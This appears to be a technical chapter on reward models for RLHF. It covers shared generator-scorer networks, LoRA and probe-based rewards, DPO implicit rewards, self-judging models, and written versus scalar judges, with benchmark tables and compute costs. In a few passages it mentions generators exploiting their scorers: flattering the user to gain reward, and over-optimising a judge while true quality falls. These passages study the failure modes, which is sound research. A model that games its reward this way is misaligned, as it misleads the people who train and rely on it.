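When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 with human feedback in 2019, they first hoped to use a single network with two output layers, for three reasons. The scalar head could reuse the hidden states the generator already computes, so a second network wouldn't have to read the answer. Reinforcement learning might also train the shared layers further and make the scores more accurate. And if the scorer improved along with the generator, it might stay strong enough that the generator couldn't exploit it.

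"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes several failed attempts to train one network to both generate and score. The paper attributes the failure to an imbalance of data. There were at most 60,000 labeled samples for the reward model and 2 million training episodes for the generator, or about 33 episodes per label. For the style tasks, which needed only 5,000 comparisons, the ratio would have been 400 to 1. Each update to the generator changes the layers under the scalar head, so the network has to keep training on the labels to go on scoring well. With so few labels, this meant many passes over the same ones, and the scorer overfitted. A separate reward model needed only one pass.

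They published no figures for the failed attempts, so we can't tell how close those attempts came to working. The imbalance has shrunk since then. InstructGPT's largest generator trained on 256,000 sampled answers, and the rankings used to train its reward model contained at least half that many answers. Meta collected even more comparisons for Llama 2. Both teams still used separate networks. More labels would not stop generating and scoring from pulling shared weights in different directions.

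### One frozen body with adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this conflict by leaving the original weights alone. A transformer layer multiplies its input *x* by large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it:

output = W x + B (A x)

*A* reduces the input to a few numbers, and *B* expands them again. Together, *A* and *B* form the adapter, and the count of numbers between them is called the rank. If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A program can keep one copy of the body in memory and switch between adapters, or turn them off to get the original network back.

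A reward model trained this way can be about as accurate as one with all its weights trained. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale et al., 2024) compared the two methods on several sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The ranges cover the ranks tested.

| Reward model accuracy | PaLM 2 S, all weights | PaLM 2 S, adapters | PaLM 2 XXS, all weights | PaLM 2 XXS, adapters |
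|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76.6% | 75.0–79.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Helpfulness | 83.2% | 80.9–82.2% | 80.2% | 77.8–79.3% |
| Summaries | 78.7% | 77.0–79.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Operating an app | 93.1% | 90.8–92.2% | 84.4% | 85.8–87.1% |

The adapters held less than 0.1% of the larger model's parameters, and training them took 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full training. Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters match full training. That slightly overstates the results for summaries, where only one of the four adapter ranks beat full training and the other three scored about 1.5 points lower. On the smallest model, adapters fell behind on three of the four tasks.

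Their reward models did not share a body with the generator, though. After training, they merged the adapters into the main weights, producing an ordinary full-size scorer. So the table shows that a scorer can work with very few weights of its own, but not what happens when it shares the rest with the generator.

#### Four roles in one network

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, did share the body. Their method, Hydra-RLHF, starts with a network that has both a next-token head and a scalar head, like the one Ziegler's team wanted. The difference is that both heads finish learning their basic jobs before reinforcement learning begins. The combined loss is

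loss = next-token loss on the preferred answer + 0.1 × pairwise loss

Every example trains both heads, so neither job has far more data than the other. The team then freezes the whole network and adds two adapters for PPO:

| Role | Adapter | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Generator's adapter | Next token |
| Reference model | None | Next token |
| Reward model | None | Score |
| Value model | Value model's adapter | Score |

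The reward model and the reference model are the same frozen network, so a single pass over an answer can give both its score and the probabilities for the KL penalty.

With Llama 7B, the weights and training state of the four roles took 53.2 GB when each role had its own network and training used adapters, but they took only 15.9 GB in Hydra. Santacroce and colleagues used the saved memory for larger batches, which cut the time per answer from 18.8 seconds to 6.5.

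GPT-4 compared the resulting generators with one another. The table shows average win rates against the other methods:

| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Fine-tuning with two heads | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| PPO with separate networks | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| PPO with a shared body and two adapters | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| PPO with a shared body and one adapter | 46.5% | 47.5% |

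The shared network performed better than separate networks at 7B. Santacroce and colleagues think this was because its reward model was better, having learned to write good answers as well as rank them. At 1.3B, separate networks performed better, and the shared network seems to have fallen behind before PPO. Two-headed fine-tuning lowered the small model's score by almost 6 points, and PPO then improved it about as much as it improved the ordinary model. The team suspects that a small network has too little capacity for both jobs.

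In the last row, the generator and the value model shared one adapter, so their updates changed the same weights, and the result was worse than without PPO. The reward model stayed frozen in every PPO run, so this failure came from the value model. It is a small-scale version of the problem with putting two heads on one network.

Hydra also restricts the preference data. The next-token head should imitate only good answers, so the team used only pairs that contain the best answer to a prompt. With rankings like InstructGPT's, this would discard at least half of the comparisons. A ranking of four answers gives three pairs instead of six, and a ranking of nine gives eight instead of 36.

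### Reading the score from hidden states

A generator's hidden states contain some information about whether its answer is right. A probe is a small network, often a single linear layer, that learns to extract such information while the larger network stays fixed.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, first tested how well a model's hidden states predict whether its solutions are correct. They averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B over each of its solutions to math problems and trained a linear classifier on the averages. At every layer, the classifier told correct solutions from incorrect ones about 80% of the time.

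Their reward model, SWIFT, works token by token. It joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long list and computes two numbers from it, a reward and a gate between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is an average of the rewards, weighted by the gates:

score = sum of (gate × reward) / sum of gates

Suppose one token has a reward of 2 and a gate of 0.9, and another has a reward of −1 and a gate of 0.1. The plain average of the rewards is 0.5, but the score is their average weighted by the gates, (1.8 − 0.1) / 1, or 1.7. The gate lets SWIFT mostly discount tokens that have little to do with whether the solution is right.

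For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. It needs roughly half a million operations per token, while an 8B reward model needs 16 billion. The team trained it on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions to each marked correct or incorrect, and then used it to pick the best of 64 solutions:

| Accuracy on MATH | One solution | Skywork 8B picks | Fine-tuned Eurus 7B picks | SWIFT picks |
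|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 48.8% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 62.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.0% | 61.6% | 57.2% | 62.8% |

Skywork's reward model was the best of the six public ones in each row. The Eurus column is the more interesting comparison, because the team had fine-tuned that reward model on the same problems and the same generators' solutions. It still did worse than the scorer that reads hidden states, despite having about 26,000 times as many parameters. Hidden states probably contain information about how unsure the generator was at each step, which may be missing from the finished text.

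SWIFT's advantage nearly disappeared on easier school mathematics, where it averaged 89.0% and the fine-tuned Eurus averaged 88.4%. Eurus was slightly ahead when the generator was Llama 3.1 8B. All of these tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results are weak evidence of how well either model would judge an essay. A team also has to train a new probe for each generator, because hidden states mean different things in different models.

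#### When the generator changes under the probe

In reinforcement learning, each update to the generator also changes the hidden states that the probe takes as input, so the same answer may get a different score.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, avoid this by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the generator from before training. They wanted to reduce invented facts in long answers from Gemma 3 12B, and used about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the program prompts the generator in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retraction or correction.

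Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for these probes and checked claims by searching the web. Scoring a correction with the trained probes was about 90 times cheaper than with Gemini. Because the probes didn't measure whether a correction was readable, the frozen copy of Gemma also judged legibility and relevance in writing, and the program multiplied all the scores together to get the reward.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction came from checking and correcting answers as the system wrote them:

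- 10 percentage points came from the generator itself, which made fewer false claims after training.
- 35 points came from putting corrections into the answer while the generator was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the false claims that the corrections fixed.

The system also chose the best of 32 corrections each time. Adding the probes and corrections to the untrained Gemma already reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Using the probes as a reward helped, but this experiment is stronger evidence for using them to monitor a model than for training against them.

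Running a probe on a frozen copy of the generator can still add almost no computation. If training already uses a reference model for the KL penalty, that model processes every answer anyway, and the probe can use its hidden states.

#### A more accurate probe that trains a worse generator

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well probes work as rewards, though they put the probes on separate Qwen3 models rather than on the generator. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The probe read the hidden state at the last token and estimated the chance that an answer met one criterion. The researchers combined these estimates into a reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions.

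| Network under the probe | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels (macro-F1) | Generator's score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The generator started at 0.232 and improved with every probe, but the most accurate probe trained the worst generator. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the highest possible score, so scores within each group differed less and GRPO had less to learn from. This is the problem of low reward variance again, and a team that uses a probe should check for it before training.

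A generator trained on written verdicts from an 8B Qwen3 model scored 0.594, lower than the one trained with the 1.7B probe. The comparison gave the probe an advantage, because it had learned from GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o also graded the final generators. The 8B judge had no such training. People preferred the probe-trained generator to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, which suggests that training with the probe did improve the generator but doesn't show which judge was better.

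The probe also lost accuracy on unfamiliar writing. The 1.7B probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on answers from Mistral and OLMo models. A generator that changes its style during training could cause a similar loss, even if the network under the probe stays frozen.

### The reward in the generator's own probabilities

A generator trained with DPO needs no added layer, because its probabilities and the reference model's already give each answer an implicit reward:

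β × log( p_trained / p_reference )

Suppose β is 0.1. If training has made one answer three times as probable, its reward is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11. If training has made another answer half as probable, its reward is −0.07. The difference is 0.18, and σ(0.18) is about 0.54, so the model predicts a 54% chance that a person would prefer the first answer.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes compound. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes 1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 7.3 times as probable and its reward is 0.2, which is higher than the reward in the previous example.

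A trained scalar head usually generalizes better than DPO's implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports that both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit reward was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact words. DPO raises the probability of the tokens in a preferred answer, which may not raise the probability of a paraphrase that uses other tokens. A scalar head computes its score from a hidden state, which is likely to be similar for the answer and its paraphrase.

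The implicit reward also can't teach its own generator anything in ordinary RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the best possible generator under a reward *r* and a KL penalty of strength β:

p_best is proportional to p_reference × e^(r/β)

If *r* is the implicit reward, then e^(r/β) is p_trained / p_reference. Multiplying this by p_reference gives p_trained, so the generator is already the best one for its own reward under the same penalty. A weaker penalty would push it further in the direction it already moved, without adding information about what people want. The implicit reward is more useful for training a different generator, or for ranking fresh answers to use as new training pairs.

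### The generator as its own judge

A generator that can follow instructions can also grade answers when prompted to. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta used this ability in a training loop. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them on a five-point scale. The team paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst, trained the model on these pairs with DPO and repeated the process with the improved model.

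Over two rounds of this training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the training used no new human labels. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the AlpacaEval judge tended to favor long answers, so part of the improvement in win rate may have been in style.

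#### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used the idea on a much larger scale in *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. For open-ended requests, it compares pairs of its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning rewards the winners. Some rubrics exist only to block tricks, such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

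To keep the judge from drifting, Moonshot first trained the model on preference data to act as a judge, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that a program could check.

#### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and uses reinforcement learning to train the generator to judge as well as to answer. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and wrote data with rubrics instead. The report calls the judge a generative reward model (GRM) and says that "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", where the actor is the generator. It claims that this gives "highly robust scoring" because the model can use its reasoning when it judges, and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

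The account of this method is one paragraph long and includes no comparison with a separate scorer, no accuracy figures for the judge, and no test in which the judge stays fixed while the generator trains. The finished model's benchmark results can't isolate the effect of self-judging from the rest of training, because DeepSeek used the method to train specialists in different fields and then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them.

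Using one network to generate and score avoids storing a second large model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a second copy would take 800 GB even at half a byte per parameter. Sharing the network could also save computation. A transformer caches intermediate results for the text it has processed, and if the rubric comes after the answer, the judge can start from the generator's cache. DeepSeek's chatbot already reuses the cache this way for small side tasks, such as deciding whether to search the web, which would otherwise need a separate small model to process the whole conversation again.

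### Does a self-judge reward its own mistakes?

The main objection to self-judging is that a model can't detect its own mistakes. If it has learned something false, it may generate the false claim and then give it a high score.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. To judge an answer, it solves the problem again and checks whether the results match. It then approves the wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, so training on these judgments makes the wrong answer more common. If the percentages were reversed, training would make the right answer more common.

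If a model is right 70% of the time on each of three questions and 30% of the time on a fourth, its average accuracy is 60%. Training it to always give its more common answer to each question raises the average to 75%, but the model now gets the fourth question wrong every time. This kind of self-judge can make a model more consistent, but it can't correct a wrong answer that the model already gives most of the time.

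The usual reply is that judging can be easier than answering, and that models judge better as they improve. A rubric helps because the judge only has to check for something specific, such as whether a proof covers the case of zero, which is easier than writing the proof. More time to reason can also help. Neither helps with a fact the model never learned, such as the name of an organ builder in a small village. A small generator may be too weak a judge even with help, as Xu and colleagues' 8B judge was when given a worked solution.

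#### Does it prefer its own style?

Language models tend to prefer their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng report that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own text had a stronger preference for it.

A model's bias toward its own style is a serious problem when it ranks itself against other models, but it matters less in GRPO. All the answers in a group come from the same generator, so a one-point bonus for its own style raises every score by one, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The subtraction doesn't remove preferences among the model's own answers. If the model gives the highest scores to its most typical answers, training will make its writing more uniform, and if it gives them to long or confident answers,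 it will write more of those. A separate reward model can have such preferences too, but a self-judge is more likely to share the generator's existing habits.

#### Does the standard move?

Each update to the generator also changes the judge. If the judge only becomes more lenient, GRPO is again unaffected, because it compares answers scored by the same version of the judge. But the team can no longer use the reward to measure progress, since the average may rise because the answers are better or because the grading is easier. The team needs a fixed evaluator to tell which.

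A change in the judge's scoring standard is harder to deal with. If the judge starts giving longer answers higher scores, the generator writes longer answers, and nothing in the loop corrects either of them. A frozen copy of the judge would keep the standard fixed, but it would require a second network. It would also give the generator a fixed target to exploit, which was one reason Ziegler's team wanted the scorer to keep learning.

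#### Anchoring the judge

Tests with known results can pull the judge back. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, show how this can work for a model that builds web pages. One network writes a page, criticizes it and then revises it. As a critic it sees only the requirements and the code, and it has to say which requirements the page meets. A program then runs the page in a browser to find out. The critic's reward for diagnosis is

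share of failed requirements it caught + share of met requirements it approved − 1

A critic that catches three of four failures and approves four of five working features gets a diagnosis reward of 0.75 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.55. A critic that approves everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. After 15 training steps, Meng and colleagues add a reward for usefulness, which is the average improvement in the page when the network revises it using the criticism. They keep the diagnosis reward so that a lucky revision can't make up for a wrong diagnosis.

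The browser can label as many pages as the network writes, so the critic doesn't run out of data as Ziegler's scorer did. The team trained all three skills together in a 9B model. Its score on WebRise, a test of working web pages, rose by 11.3 points to 41.5, and its first drafts improved too. Joint training also worked better than training in stages. So learning to judge doesn't have to make a network worse at generating, even when both tasks update all the same weights.

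The reward for the pages came from the browser, never from the critic, so the experiment doesn't test the riskier part of self-judging, where the model's own judgments determine what it learns. That part matters most for requests that no program can check, such as a condolence letter. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both depend on judging skills transferring to such requests from checkable tasks or a few human annotations. A direct test would train the same generator twice on open-ended requests, once with itself as the judge and once with a frozen copy that had received the same training in judging. People would then compare the results.

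## Should a reward model output a number or write out its judgment?

Judges that reason in writing are often more accurate than reward models that only output a number, but they need several times as much computation and don't always train better generators. In mathematics, generators improved most when a capable judge reasoned before scoring. In the most detailed experiment on creative writing, judges that answered immediately usually trained the better generator, although the evaluator in that experiment may have favored them.

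### Three forms of output

A scalar reward model reads one answer and turns the last hidden state into a number. A generative judge can do nearly the same thing with a single token. It reads the request and two answers, then outputs "A" or "B". The output layer gives each token a score by multiplying the hidden state *h* by that token's weights. If we ignore all the other tokens, the probability of "A" is

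P(A) = σ( (w_A − w_B) · h )

A judge that outputs a single token, the letter of the better answer, amounts to a scalar head applied to a pair of answers. Training it to output the right letter minimizes the same kind of loss as the pairwise loss. But the judge can compare the two answers side by side, and its output layer starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones.

A judge that reasons first makes another pass through the network for each token it writes, while a one-token judge has to reach its verdict in a single pass. Later tokens can use the results of earlier ones, so if two answers disagree about a sum, the reasoning judge can do the sum before choosing.

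Written judgments have drawbacks that scalar scores don't. A judge may favor whichever answer comes first, and it may give a different verdict when run again on the same answers. Grading answers one at a time avoids the order effect, but if the grades are whole numbers from 1 to 10, many answers will tie.

### How does a judge learn to reason?

Preference data records which answer won but gives no example of a good argument for that verdict. Reinforcement learning can train a judge without such examples by rewarding only the verdict. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each earns 1 for picking the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of eight judgments are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each right judgment an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. This makes all the reasoning in a right judgment more probable,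 whether or not it was sound.

The gain over other training methods can be large. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tried several ways of training a 4B judge to compare stories:

| Training of the 4B judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own reasoning when the verdict was right | 60.7% |
| Imitating the reasoning of a 32B model | 64.7% |
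| GRPO on the verdict | 83.2% |

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach without human labels. To get pairs with a known winner, they deliberately created losing answers. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer had the wrong result. To discourage the judge from favoring the first answer, they showed it each pair in both orders and rewarded it only if it was right both times. The trained judges listed criteria, wrote their own answer for comparison and rechecked whether the given answers were correct.

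Raychev and colleagues added a consistency bonus when most of the judgments were right in both orders, but it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct judgment in a group, which also doubled the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own criteria, or principles, then critique the answers and score each from 1 to 10. It received a reward of +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Without the principles, its average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

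### Are written judgments more accurate?

The DeepSeek team also trained other kinds of reward model from the same base model, Gemma 2 27B, each on all the training data it could use, so their results are one of the closest comparisons of output forms. PPE is the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, and RMB is another test of choosing the best answer.

| Output | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
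|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Written critique, then a number from a scalar head | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Written judgment (DeepSeek-GRM) | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32 written judgments, added up | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| 32 written judgments, best half added up | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With a single written judgment, the reward model scored only 1.3 points higher on average than the scalar model. It did much better on two of the four tests and worse on the other two. It trailed the scalar model most on mathematics, science and programming answers that can be checked, which is surprising because reasoning should help there.

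Whitehouse and colleagues got better results on the same kind of question with a larger judge:

| Judge | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| J1 8B, 32 judgments | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| J1 70B, 32 judgments | 67.0 | 73.7 |

Training the 70B judge to reason added 7 points on checkable answers but almost nothing on human preferences. DeepSeek's 27B scalar model matched human preferences better than any judge in this table. So reasoning seems to help most when the judge has something to work out and is capable enough to do it.

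Size may matter more for reward models that write out their judgments than for those that output a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar reward models outperformed generative ones at 7B or 8B but gained little from growing to 70B, while generative ones improved substantially between 7B and 32B. The models compared also differed in other ways, such as their training data.

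#### How much do extra judgments help?

A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A written judgment varies from sample to sample, so a team can sample several and take a majority vote or add up the scores. Adding also makes the scale finer. One score from 1 to 10 has 10 possible values, but the sum of 32 such scores has 289.

Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM's average score rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgment to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. This overstates the practical benefit, because a single judgment scored 69.9 when the model always chose the most probable next token, only 1.1 points below the score with 32. J1 gained 1.5 points at 8B and 0.8 at 70B from 32 judgments.

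The best DeepSeek result needed a filter that discarded the less reliable half of the judgments. With the filter, eight judgments scored 72.0, higher than 32 judgments without it. The filter was a scalar reward model trained to recognize sound judgments, so the most accurate system in that comparison used both written judgments and numeric scores.

### What do written judgments cost?

Suppose the generator has *N* parameters and writes a 500-token answer. By the operation counts used for InstructGPT, writing the answer, running the reference model and updating the generator take 10*N* operations per token, or 5,000*N* in total. A scalar reward model of the same size takes 1,000*N* operations to read the answer. A judge of the same size that reads the answer and writes 1,000 tokens about it takes 3,000*N*, because it processes 1,500 tokens.

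Without a value model, scoring therefore adds 20% to the computation with a scalar reward model and 60% with a written judgment. With the same computation, a team could use a scalar reward model three times as large as the model that writes judgments.

Sampling many judgments takes far more compute. Even if the judge reads the answer only once, writing 32 judgments takes about 65,000*N* operations, 13 times as many as the rest of the training on that answer.

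Comparing pairs can take just as much compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and each comparison requires reading 1,000 tokens and writing another 1,000. The rest of the training takes 80,000*N* operations for 16 answers.

| Scoring 16 answers | Judge calls | Operations | Added to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score for each answer | 16 | 16,000*N* | 20% |
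| Written grade for each answer | 16 | 48,000*N* | 60% |
| Written comparison with the next answer | 16 | 64,000*N* | 80% |
| Written comparison with one fixed answer, in both orders | 30 | 120,000*N* | 150% |
| One-token verdict on every pair | 120 | 240,000*N* | 300% |
| Written comparison of every pair | 120 | 480,000*N* | 600% |

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's team arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with the next. This needs as many comparisons as there are answers, but each answer's reward depends on only two comparisons, so a mediocre answer between two bad ones may look better than it should. Yang and colleagues went back to comparing every pair for their later model.

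*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks one answer at random and compares all the others with it. If that fixed answer is very bad, nearly all the others will beat it, and the comparisons will show little about which is best.

These percentages fall when the generator reasons at length and the judge sees only the final answer. If the generator writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the rest of the training takes 105,000*N* operations per answer. A written grade then adds about 3%, and comparing all pairs of 16 answers adds 29%. If the judge is larger than the generator, as in NVIDIA's case, the percentages rise in proportion to the judge's size.

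NVIDIA's team found that when the judge couldn't see the generator's reasoning, the reasoning quickly grew longer during training, because nothing in the judge's score discouraged it. They added a bonus for answers that used less reasoning than others in the same group and an equal penalty for those that used more, which kept the group's total reward unchanged.

Written judgments also take time. A 1,000-token judgment of a 500-token answer takes twice as many steps to write as the answer did. Training has to wait for the judgment unless the judge runs while the generator works on other prompts.

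### Which judge trains the better storyteller?

Raychev and colleagues compared one-token and reasoning judges in training as well as on a test set. They chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good.

The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a gold evaluator from Qwen3 32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It gives a one-token verdict and agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs held back for testing.
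2. The gold evaluator relabeled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and these labels trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. At each size, an "answer-only" judge learned the right letter through supervised fine-tuning, and a "thinking" judge learned to reason through GRPO.
3. Generators of 0.6B to 8B parameters wrote two stories for each prompt. A judge compared them in both orders, and the generator trained on the result with DPO. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the program dropped the pair.

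Every 10 training steps, each generator wrote stories for the same set of prompts. The gold evaluator compared stories from different generators and stages of training, and Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A generator rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

The thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. In training, the answer-only judges did better in seven of eight pairings of a generator and a judge size:

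| Generator | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge at the generator's peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the ratings, not how much the results would vary if the team retrained the models.

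Generators trained by thinking judges also lost more quality after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run with a 4B generator and a 4B thinking judge, the judge's rating of the generator rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the generator's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Further training could make a judge more accurate but less useful. The team saved a 4B thinking judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a generator. The version that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better generator than a later one that was right 82.3% of the time. GRPO rewards any reasoning that ends in the right verdict. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a judge may therefore learn arguments that work for Reddit stories but fail on the generator's.

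#### Larger judges helped

Judge size made a clear difference. The table shows the average gold rating of a 4B generator over the five best points in its training:

| Judge | Answer-only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | Not among the six best runs |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

Replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the score by 163 points, equivalent to winning about 72% of comparisons. An 8B generator trained with the 4B judge reached 1645, so the larger judge helped about as much as doubling the generator's size.

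Among the thinking judges, the 8B one trained a slightly better generator than the 14B one. Across all sizes, the team estimates that doubling the judge's size added about 136 points with answer-only judges and 116 with thinking judges. These estimates come from only eight runs of each type.

#### How far can the evaluator be trusted?

The two types of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. Supervised fine-tuning might produce a better training signal than GRPO for reasons unrelated to written reasoning, so the results can't isolate the effect of that reasoning.

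A more serious concern is that the gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. The answer-only judges share its format, model family and training method. On stories unlike any in the training data, they may make the same mistakes as the gold evaluator, and those mistakes would count as good judgment.

Raychev and colleagues made a small check with a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B. It compared stories from generators at their peaks and preferred those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive:

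| Setting (4B generator) | Wins for answer-only training | Wins expected from the gold ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4B judges | 17 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| 14B judges | 25 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

The right-hand column converts the leads in the earlier table into win rates. If the gold evaluator's ratings matched the second judge's standard of quality, answer-only training should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons, or 75%. The 95% interval around the actual result is 42% to 63%, well below that. At least part of the advantage therefore seems to be specific to the gold evaluator. However, the second judge is another answer-only Qwen3 model and followed different instructions, so its choices don't establish which stories people would prefer.

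High ratings also hid a lack of variety. When a 4B answer-only judge trained a 4B generator, 94% of the generator's stories at its peak began with the same line. A reader might like any one of these stories, but a user who asked for several would immediately notice the repetition.

### Does reasoning help more in mathematics?

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen3 generator with GRPO on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to check. The reward models did not see the correct answers. The team then tested the generator on five mathematics competitions and a set of physics problems.

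| Reward model | Size | Output | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene | 8B | Number | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-V2, built on Llama 3.1 | 8B | Number | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath | 7B | Number | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 8B | Written | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 1.7B | Written | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 32B | Written | 41.9 | 16.5 |
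| GPT-OSS, prompted | 120B | Written | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3, trained as a judge | 32B | Written | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The best judge was about four times as large as the scalar reward models, so its lead doesn't prove that writing out a judgment helps. The 1.7B judge is stronger evidence because it gave better results than scalar models more than four times its size, despite starting from the same model as the generator and having no training as a judge. Even if it wrote 1,000 tokens for every 500-token answer, it would use less computation than the scalar models did.

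Writing out the judgment was not enough by itself to beat all the scalar models. The prompted Llama model trained a better generator than Athene did, but a slightly worse one than the other two scalar models. It has the same base as Skywork's scalar model, and the generators trained with the two got almost the same scores in mathematics. The Qwen3 models may have done better because they are good at mathematics and have learned to reason at length.

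To train the 32B judge, the team collected 16 answers to each problem from the generator, and GPT-OSS-120B marked them right or wrong. The judge learned from a balanced set of about 18,800 examples to reproduce those marks. Training added 1.5 points in mathematics and 2.3 in physics over prompting the same model.

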